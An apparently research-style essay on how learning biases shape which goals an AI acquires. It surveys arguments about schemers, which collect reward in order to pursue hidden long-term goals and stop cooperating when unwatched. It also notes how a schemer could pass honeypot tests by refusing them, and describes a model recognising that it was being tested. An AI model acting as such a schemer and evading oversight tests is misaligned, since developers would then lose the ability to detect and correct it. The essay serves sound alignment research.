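To predict which of several motives an AI will acquire when all of them earn the same reward, researchers need to know something about the prior, meaning the learning process's built-in biases. A bias towards simplicity seems to favour schemers, which are AIs that collect reward as a means to some other long-term goal. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to collect reward, so training could settle on a very simple one. An AI that pursues reward itself or the intended goal must have that particular goal, even if simpler ones exist.

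In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates how many weights this could save. Suppose a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Representing honesty then takes at most about a million weights, or a millionth of the network.

Even this overstates how much a schemer saves by having a simpler goal, because a schemer has to understand honesty too. A simpler goal reduces only the weights needed to connect a concept to the AI's behaviour. If the network has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. At one weight per bit, choosing the simplest goal over a typical one saves at most about 50 weights. Carlsmith admits that treating a network like a filing system is crude, but the calculation gives little reason to expect a large advantage for schemers.

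A very strong preference for simple goals would also imply strange outcomes. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, an AI trained to collect gold coins might acquire that goal instead. Carlsmith finds this implausible, and it does not match the results from the maze agents, whose acquired values all related to what they had seen in training.

A bias toward faster reasoning favours motives other than scheming, because a schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. A reward-seeker can skip this, and an AI with narrow drives may not need to reason about reward at all. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than having a simpler goal helps it. Developers could increase this disadvantage by giving the AI less time to think. However, a schemer might learn habits that save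 it from repeating the reasoning in every task.

A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's proposal objected that slowness matters only if it reduces reward, which would make it part of selection rather than the prior. Mallen agreed that this holds in some cases, such as a penalty for long answers. But whatever the reward, a language model's architecture allows it only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces each token.

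### Counting the goals that fit

The best-known argument for expecting schemers is based on counting possible goals. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that earns the reward because it values coins must have that particular goal, while a schemer that earns it to gain power later could want paperclips, staples or happiness. Many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to value coins, so if training were equally likely to produce any AI with a high reward, it would nearly always produce a schemer.

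Carlsmith does not accept this strict version. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may eat at a Mexican restaurant even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one. Training could likewise favor one kind of AI over another, however many there are of each. Even if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by $2^{100}$ to one, 100 extra training steps would be enough to overcome the difference if each step could halve the possibilities.

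Carlsmith still thinks scheming is a serious possibility because so many routes lead to it. He puts the probability at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat better than human-level, has coherent goals, and understands its own training.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the examples perfectly is

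$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}$$

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems, yet the network learned to add. Bad solutions were also within reach. In an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, ordinary training found a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data. Some networks close to it fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

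"Equally likely" has no meaning until someone specifies which outcomes are equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. In the same way, the chance of a schemer depends on how training finds a network.

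Defenders of counting, including Evan Hubinger, reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions, because training searches through settings. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Suppose the weights contain 40 bits. A function that needs 10 particular bits leaves 30 free, so $2^{30}$ settings produce it. A function that needs 30 particular bits leaves 10 free, so $2^{10}$ settings produce it, about a million times fewer. On this count, more settings produce addition than memorise random answers, so networks should generalise. Counting settings therefore amounts to the same prior as favouring simple functions.

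This reply answers the example about addition, but it also makes the argument depend on the weighting. Nobody knows the right weighting for real networks well enough to say whether more of it falls on schemers, and Hubinger accepts that this is poorly understood. A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answered that safe goals would be a tiny fraction under almost any weighting that didn't specifically favour them. The post's author replied that, similarly, only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would build a clever animal would also give it legs, yet evolution produces clever animals with legs.

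The table of saliencies that Brown and Young fitted to maze agents is the kind of weighting this debate needs, but it covers only a handful of colours and shapes for one type of network. Without a similar weighting for the goals of language models, the number of possible goals is weak evidence about which ones the models will acquire.

Evidence from small agents may not settle the matter either. Langosco and colleagues corrected most of their CoinRun agent's behaviour by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, although countless wrong goals would still have been consistent with the training. Defenders of the counting argument reply that this agent could not scheme. They argue that once an AI can work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, it will collect the coin wherever it is, whatever that goal may be, so no training level will distinguish the right goal from the wrong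 ones.

Belrose and Pope doubt that counting goals makes sense. They see a goal as a summary of behaviour that comes from many context-bound habits, a view close to shard theory. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. They put the probability of scheming at 0.1% or less.

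### Motives that improve faster

A motive can also win because the AI gets better at acting on it more quickly. *Physics of RL* (2026), a forum post, explores this with a model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let $p$ be the chance that it does, $a$ the average reward when it does and $b$ the average reward when it doesn't. The expected reward is

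$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Training can raise $a$ and $b$ as well as change $p$. Reasoning about reward may spread because it works better from the start, which the post calls a skill gap. It may also start out no better but improve faster, for instance because it helps the model discover good strategies. The post calls this rate of improvement learnability. A reader commented that the behavioral selection model had lacked the idea of learnability.

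Reasoning about reward is at a disadvantage if it starts out rare. Suppose an agent reasons about reward with probability $p$, and succeeds with probability $a$ when it does and $b$ when it doesn't. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, its push on $p$ (measured in log-odds) is $p(1-p)(a-b)$, and its push on $b$ (also in log-odds) is $(1-p)\,b\,(1-b)$. When $p$ is 1%, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.4, the push on $p$ is 0.005 and the push on $b$ is 0.24, nearly 50 times as strong. The agent's ordinary skill soon closes the gap, and reasoning about reward loses its advantage before it has spread.

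Variety in the training tasks can reverse this. Suppose there are 100 tasks, a habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully from each task to the others, and ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The combined push on $p$ is now 0.5, about twice the push on $b$. If $p$ started at 0.1%, it would take about 1,000 tasks to produce the same push. Similarly, in the post's simulations, the less a model reasons about reward at first, the more varied its training has to be before the habit takes over, and the relationship is close to linear on a log-log plot.

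This assumes that reasoning about reward transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. Many other abilities transfer well too. A reader gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many tasks but unrelated to seeking reward.

The post's author calls several other assumptions unrealistic, including that improving at one way of doing a task never helps with the other. If ordinary skills also helped an AI that reasons about reward, the habit of reasoning about reward would spread more easily. But another reader pointed out that the post's model includes no penalty for learning a skill. If reasoning about reward only works by drawing on ordinary skills, it might not be worth learning in addition to them.

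*Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, by the research organisation Geodesic, describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect. Training strengthens the strategies a model already tries, so early differences between models can grow.

### Reflection and further training

In a later clarification, Mallen wrote that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. An AI that thinks about its own goals could find that two of them conflict and give one up, even if both had earned it reward. Mallen also expects AIs to influence one another's motives as people do through culture, once they can remember more and communicate better. The original proposal already included the caveat that a simple causal graph won't predict much if each step of training depends heavily on what the AI learned in earlier steps.

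Developers also make an AI's motives harder to predict, because they test models and retrain those they don't like. One such test openly offers an AI a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker accepts and reveals its motive, while a schemer has a reason to refuse. Such testing could therefore remove reward-seekers but leave schemers.

### What researchers can test now

*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment to test the claim about variety. Researchers would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune a language model to reason that way occasionally, and then apply reinforcement learning on one task or on many. If the theory is right, this reasoning should be able to become dominant from a lower starting rate when there are more tasks. The experiment could also measure how well each kind of skill transfers, which is currently an assumption.

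Turner has described what evidence would count against the prediction about reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. Repeating the experiment with a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI would show whether the first model had imitated stories about AIs that seek reward. This would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the starting state.

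Telling a reward-seeker from a schemer is harder. Offering a reward for harmful behaviour works only if the AI believes the offer, and models often notice when they are being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 took a stated conflict between users and the grader to be a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Training beliefs into a model through documents is meant to avoid this problem. Researchers could use this method to make the model believe that an offer is genuine, or that developers will retrain any model that accepts.

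Researchers could also begin to study whether reflection changes a model's values. They could measure the model's choices between things it values, have it discuss its goals at length with copies of itself without any further reward, and then measure the same choices again. If the choices changed in a consistent direction, selection during training would not be enough to predict them.

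## Measuring how much comes from the learner and how much from the reward

Changing one thing at a time can show that the reward matters, or that the architecture does, but not how much each matters compared with the other. Researchers can measure this with a crossed, or factorial, experiment, in which they train every kind of learner with every kind of reward. The experiment also shows whether a learner's biases matter more under some rewards than others, which often seems to be the case. For example, coin-flip rewards helped Qwen much more than OLMo, although both improved when only correct answers earned a reward.

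### Two rewards and two learners

A full experiment would have five steps.

1. Choose several rewards, including some that fit more than one value and some that fit only one.
2. Choose several architectures, learning rules and starting states, and combine them all with each reward.
3. Train every combination with several random seeds.
4. Check that each agent can find each test object when nothing else is present.
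5. Offer the agents choices in which the cues come apart, and record what they choose.

In a small invented example, some training mazes contain only a yellow line, and others contain a red line and a yellow gem. An ambiguous reward is the same for every object, so an agent that seeks lines and an agent that seeks yellow things both get the maximum. A clear reward is given only for lines. In the test, agents choose between a red line (object A) and a yellow gem (object B). The table shows how often they choose A, averaged over many seeds.

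| Reward | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Clear | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average | 87.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

Each result is the sum of four parts:

$$p_{rl} = \mu + a_r + b_l + c_{rl}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average of 72.5. The reward effect $a_r$ is 22.5 points up or down, because the two rewards average 95 and 50. The learner effect $b_l$ is 15 points up or down. The remaining term, the interaction $c_{rl}$, is also 15 points up or down, because the choice of learner matters a great deal under the ambiguous reward but not at all under the clear one.

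The variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean. In a balanced experiment like this one, it is the sum of the squared effects:

$$22.5^2 + 15^2 + 15^2 = 506.25 + 225 + 225 = 956.25$$

The reward therefore accounts for about 53% of the variance, the learner for 23.5% and the interaction for 23.5%.

### Why the shares depend on the experiment

Even with the same learners, the shares depend on which rewards the experimenter uses. An experimenter who used only the ambiguous reward would attribute all of the variance to the learner. With only the clear reward, there would be no variance to divide. With one clear reward and three ambiguous ones that all gave the same results, the learner's share would be 48%, the reward's 36% and the interaction's 16%.

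The reward's share also depends on the scale used to measure the choices. Many statisticians would analyse these choices as log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the reward's share in the original experiment rises from 53% to 69%.

Geneticists have the same problem with heritability. Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) calls this kind of calculation a "local analysis" in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, because the genetic share depends on which environments the population lives in, and the environmental share depends on which genes it has. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd.

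Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. This can happen in the maze example. With two clear rewards and one ambiguous one, the variance is 750. If the experimenter trains every agent with the ambiguous reward, the variance rises to 900, although the reward no longer varies.

Lewontin's alternative is the norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. For the maze agents, this is the table of choices. Researchers should publish this table even if they also report shares, because the shares can be calculated from it and it also shows where the learner matters.

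The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Heritability* describes a thought experiment with two students, one 6 feet 2 inches tall and the other 4 feet 2 inches. An experimenter clones both and raises each clone in the other student's environment. If each clone grows as tall as its original, the difference in height came from genes, and if the heights swap, it came from the environment. Most philosophers of biology now think heritability estimates are misleading about the causes of human traits, though a few, such as Neven Sesardic, defend them. They disagree partly about whether interactions between genes and environment are small enough to ignore. Researchers can settle the equivalent question for artificial agents by training each learner with each reward, but only for the learners and rewards they try.

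Genes and environments can also be correlated. A tall child may get more basketball practice, and researchers running a twin study could then attribute the effect of practice to genes. An agent with a slight early liking for gems will likewise reach more gems and get more practice at finding them. A crossed experiment counts both the initial liking and the extra practice as the learner's effect. Researchers can separate the two by training every learner on the same recorded experience, as Mao and colleagues did with stored answers.

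### Crossed experiments with language models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of example responses, one from each model's original fine-tuning. They trained each model on each set with three seeds, then measured 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, such as choosing a higher figure because the question happened to mention a high number.

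Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and compared the distances between models. Models that shared a pretrained network were on average 11% closer to each other than to the rest, while models that shared fine-tuning data were only 4% closer. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. They conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining.

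The comparison supports this for the models and data tested, but an 11% difference leaves a lot of variation within each group. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters. It varied the examples the models learned to imitate rather than rewards, and it measured errors of judgement rather than goals. Still, it is one of the few studies of language models with this design.

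When a study doesn't test every combination of factors, the shares of variance it assigns to them can total more than 100%. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports how different models learned Bashkir, a language spoken mainly in Russia. The training method accounted for 73% of the variance in how well the models predicted text, the architecture for 54% and the seed for 13%, a total of 140%. The small GPT-2 models had used only full fine-tuning and the larger models only a parameter-efficient method, so the analysis attributed much of the same variation to both method and architecture. The ranking also depended on the outcome measured. Architecture accounted for 81% of the variance in a measure of whether the models kept to Bashkir, and method for 27%.

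Differences between seeds can also be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when the same fine-tuning was repeated with only the seed changed, the variation between runs was about twice the error from using a limited number of test questions, which is the error researchers usually report. In the maze example, suppose single runs typically differ from their average by 20 points. Two identical learners with one run each would then differ by about 28 points, nearly half the gap between learners 1 and 2. With 16 runs each, their averages would differ by about 7.

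Rewards that come from a trained model create another difficulty, because that model has learning biases too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same human preference data and settings. The models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma version favoured words about love and relationships. Among ten leading reward models from various developers, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how much their word rankings differed.

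If an experimenter builds a new reward model from each language model, the reward changes along with the learner. To separate their effects, the experimenter could score every learner's answers with the same finished reward model, then repeat the experiment with a different reward model.

### Measures that avoid a single share

One alternative is to count the trials a learner needs to reach a fixed standard, which psychologists call trials to criterion. The nectar-feeding bats, for example, needed thousands of times more trials to choose by shape than to learn a location. The two-weight learner, trained on one cue at a time with a step size of 0.4, needs five trials to predict at least 90% of the reward from A and 22 from B. With a step size of 0.2, it needs 11 and 45. The counts depend on the step size, but B takes a little over four times as long in both cases, so the ratio describes the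 learner's bias better than the counts do.

Counts for separate cues don't show what happens when the cues compete. A learner that quickly picks up each of two cues separately may still ignore one when both predict the reward. Brown and Young's saliency matrix covers some of these effects.

Researchers can also measure how much contrary evidence it takes to overturn a preference, as Warstadt and colleagues did with language models' preferences for grammatical or superficial cues. They first trained each model to classify sentences by one cue alone and excluded results for any cue the model could not use, so that they would not mistake a lack of ability for a preference.

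The preferences varied greatly between pairs of cues, so a single figure for how much a model prefers grammar would be misleading. Most of the models chose the grammatical cue over sentence length without any contrary evidence, but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. In a task that paired irregular verbs with capitalisation, the model with the most pretraining learned to use the verbs when ten sentences in 10,000 were contrary, while the model with the least never did, even with 100.

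Christian and colleagues varied the number of human preferences in a similar way. Their Llama and Gemma reward models needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to overcome their difference on words about achievement and relationships. A reward model built from Qwen still differed from both after training on that many pairs. In one run they tracked closely, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of training. More training on the same data would therefore probably not have closed it.

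The size of the reward can also measure the learner's bias. In the maze example, the experimenter could give a larger reward for one object than for the other in mazes that contain both. Suppose each extra 0.1 of reward doubles the odds that an agent will choose the object with the larger reward in the test. Learner 1 chooses the line four times as often as the gem, so the gem's reward must be 0.2 larger to make the choice even. For learner 2, the line's reward must be 0.2 larger. The difference between the learners is then equivalent to 0.4 of reward, which puts bias and reward on one scale. In practice, the experimenter would have to measure the effect of each increase, because it might not be so regular.

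A more abstract approach measures learning bias as information. A learner whose biases suit a task needs fewer examples, as Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*. They fixed the amount of training and asked how much bias a task requires, whereas trials to criterion measure how much training a given learner needs.

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, give a more flexible definition. Choose a broad set of possible solutions, usually ones that fit the training data, and draw one at random. The bias needed to reach a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ is

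$$I(\varepsilon) = -\log_2 P(\text{test error} \le \varepsilon)$$

in bits. If one solution in 1,024 is good enough, the task requires 10 bits of bias beyond what the training data provide.

They estimated that recognising handwritten digits requires 2,568 bits of bias when solutions are drawn from a very broad class of smooth functions, but only 37.6 bits when solutions are drawn from trained neural networks. Choosing a neural network therefore supplies most of the bias this task requires. The estimate depends heavily on which set the solutions are drawn from, just as variance shares depend on the rewards and learners in the experiment.

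The estimate also depends on extrapolation. A requirement of 37.6 bits means that about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the target error. Nobody can train that many, so Boopathy and colleagues trained a sample, fitted a curve to the networks' errors and used it to estimate how rare networks that reach the target would be. A small mistake in the shape of the curve could change the result a lot.

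Bits measure how much bias a task needs, but they don't show which cue a learner favours. One could apply the idea to values by measuring how rare a particular preference is among trained agents. For example, Agent-439's preference for a white gem was a one-in-512 result among the maze agents, or 9 bits, though a rate based on a single agent is very uncertain.

### A different goal or a different way of planning

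All the measures based on choices are also limited because the same choice can reflect a difference in goals or a difference in how agents pursue the same goal. For example, a maze agent may go to the yellow gem because it values yellow, or because it values lines but can't see the red line.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers in this field call the goal a reward function, but here it means what the agent is trying to achieve, which may differ from the reward used in training. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the agent's behaviour as

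$$\pi = p(R)$$

where $R$ is the goal and $p$ is the planner, meaning whatever turns the goal into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the goal. An agent that always goes to the gem could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reach the gem | Always takes the best action for its goal |
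| Avoid the gem | Always takes the worst action for its goal |
| Anything at all | Goes to the gem regardless |

Testing the agent in more mazes can't distinguish the three descriptions, since they make the same predictions everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two either, even though they seem absurd. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens a description, and a planner that ignores its goal can be simpler than a realistic account of human desires and mistakes. This part of their argument is less formal than the first theorem, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

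Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two problems in inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The first is that several goals may lead to the same behaviour, even if researchers know how the agent plans. Observing the agent in several environments can reduce this ambiguity, and some of it is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. The second is that researchers may be wrong about how the agent plans, in which case more observations can make them more confident in a false conclusion. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to find a completely accurate model of human planning, so they study how much error each method can tolerate.

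Researchers therefore need some assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student misjudged the time, not that the student enjoys losing sleep over missed deadlines. They conclude this because they already know something about what students want and how people plan.

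Shah and colleagues tested assumptions of this kind on simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some agents were overconfident or too cautious, and others were short-sighted or easily tempted by nearby rewards. The researchers assumed that each agent planned the same way in similar environments. In one version, they also knew its goal in some of those environments, and in another, they assumed that it planned fairly well. They trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, then used it to infer the agent's unknown goals. This worked better than assuming the wrong kind of planning, but the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit.

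In a crossed experiment, the agents trained with the clear reward can provide some of the missing knowledge. If only one goal earns the full reward in training, and an agent earns it across many varied mazes, it is reasonable to guess that the agent values that goal. Researchers can then use its remaining mistakes to learn how this kind of learner plans, and allow for similar mistakes when they interpret agents trained with the ambiguous reward. They must still assume that the two groups plan alike, which might be false if the agents trained with the clear reward also learned to navigate better. Researchers can rule out some simpler errors, such as the invisible red line, by checking that each agent can find every object on its own.

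Researchers can report how a learner affects choices without solving this problem. They need the extra assumptions to call that effect a difference in values, or to predict what the agents will do when they can see more or plan better.

### What is feasible for the largest models

A crossed experiment with three rewards, three architectures, three learning rules, three starting states and five seeds per combination would take 405 training runs. This is realistic for maze agents, since Brown and Young trained 298. For language models, the architectures and starting states add the most expense. If each starting state came from a different pretraining text, researchers would have to pretrain nine models, one for each combination of architecture and text, before training with any reward.

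Engineers often leave out some combinations to save money when they expect interactions to be small, but that would be risky here. In the maze example, an experimenter who skipped learner 2 with the ambiguous reward and assumed no interaction would predict that this learner chooses the line 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to pretrain one model and give copies of it different further training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) did this with Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-weight model. Nine copies were each trained on a different amount of text meant to suppress misalignment, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, with all other settings the same. Every copy that received at least 100 million tokens was much less misaligned than the untreated model, but more text did not reliably help. Because there was only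 one copy for each amount, some of the differences between copies may be ordinary variation between runs.

Branching from one checkpoint in this way can separate the effects of rewards, later learning rules and seeds. Branching from several points in pretraining, as Mao and colleagues did to measure reachability, can also separate the effect of the starting state. But all the branches share an architecture and any quirks of the original pretraining run.

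Publicly released models let researchers compare architectures without paying for pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues released the 12 models they had pretrained, and Christian and colleagues released checkpoints of their reward models. Researchers can save checkpoints like these and use drift measures, such as those in *Value Drifts*, to compare a model's opinions throughout training. But models from different companies usually differ in architecture, pretraining text and learning rule at once, so comparing Llama with Gemma measures only the combined effect of these differences in the learner.

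Researchers can vary all the parts independently only in smaller models. Warstadt and colleagues did 3,471 fine-tuning runs on 13 models, which would be far too expensive with a frontier model. But biases can change with size. Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves in 21 pairings of Llama, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and Gemma, with 2 to 27 billion. When asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally widened as the models grew. Researchers would therefore need to repeat a crossed experiment at several sizes, and check whether the table of choices changes in a regular way, before using it to predict the preferences of a much larger model.
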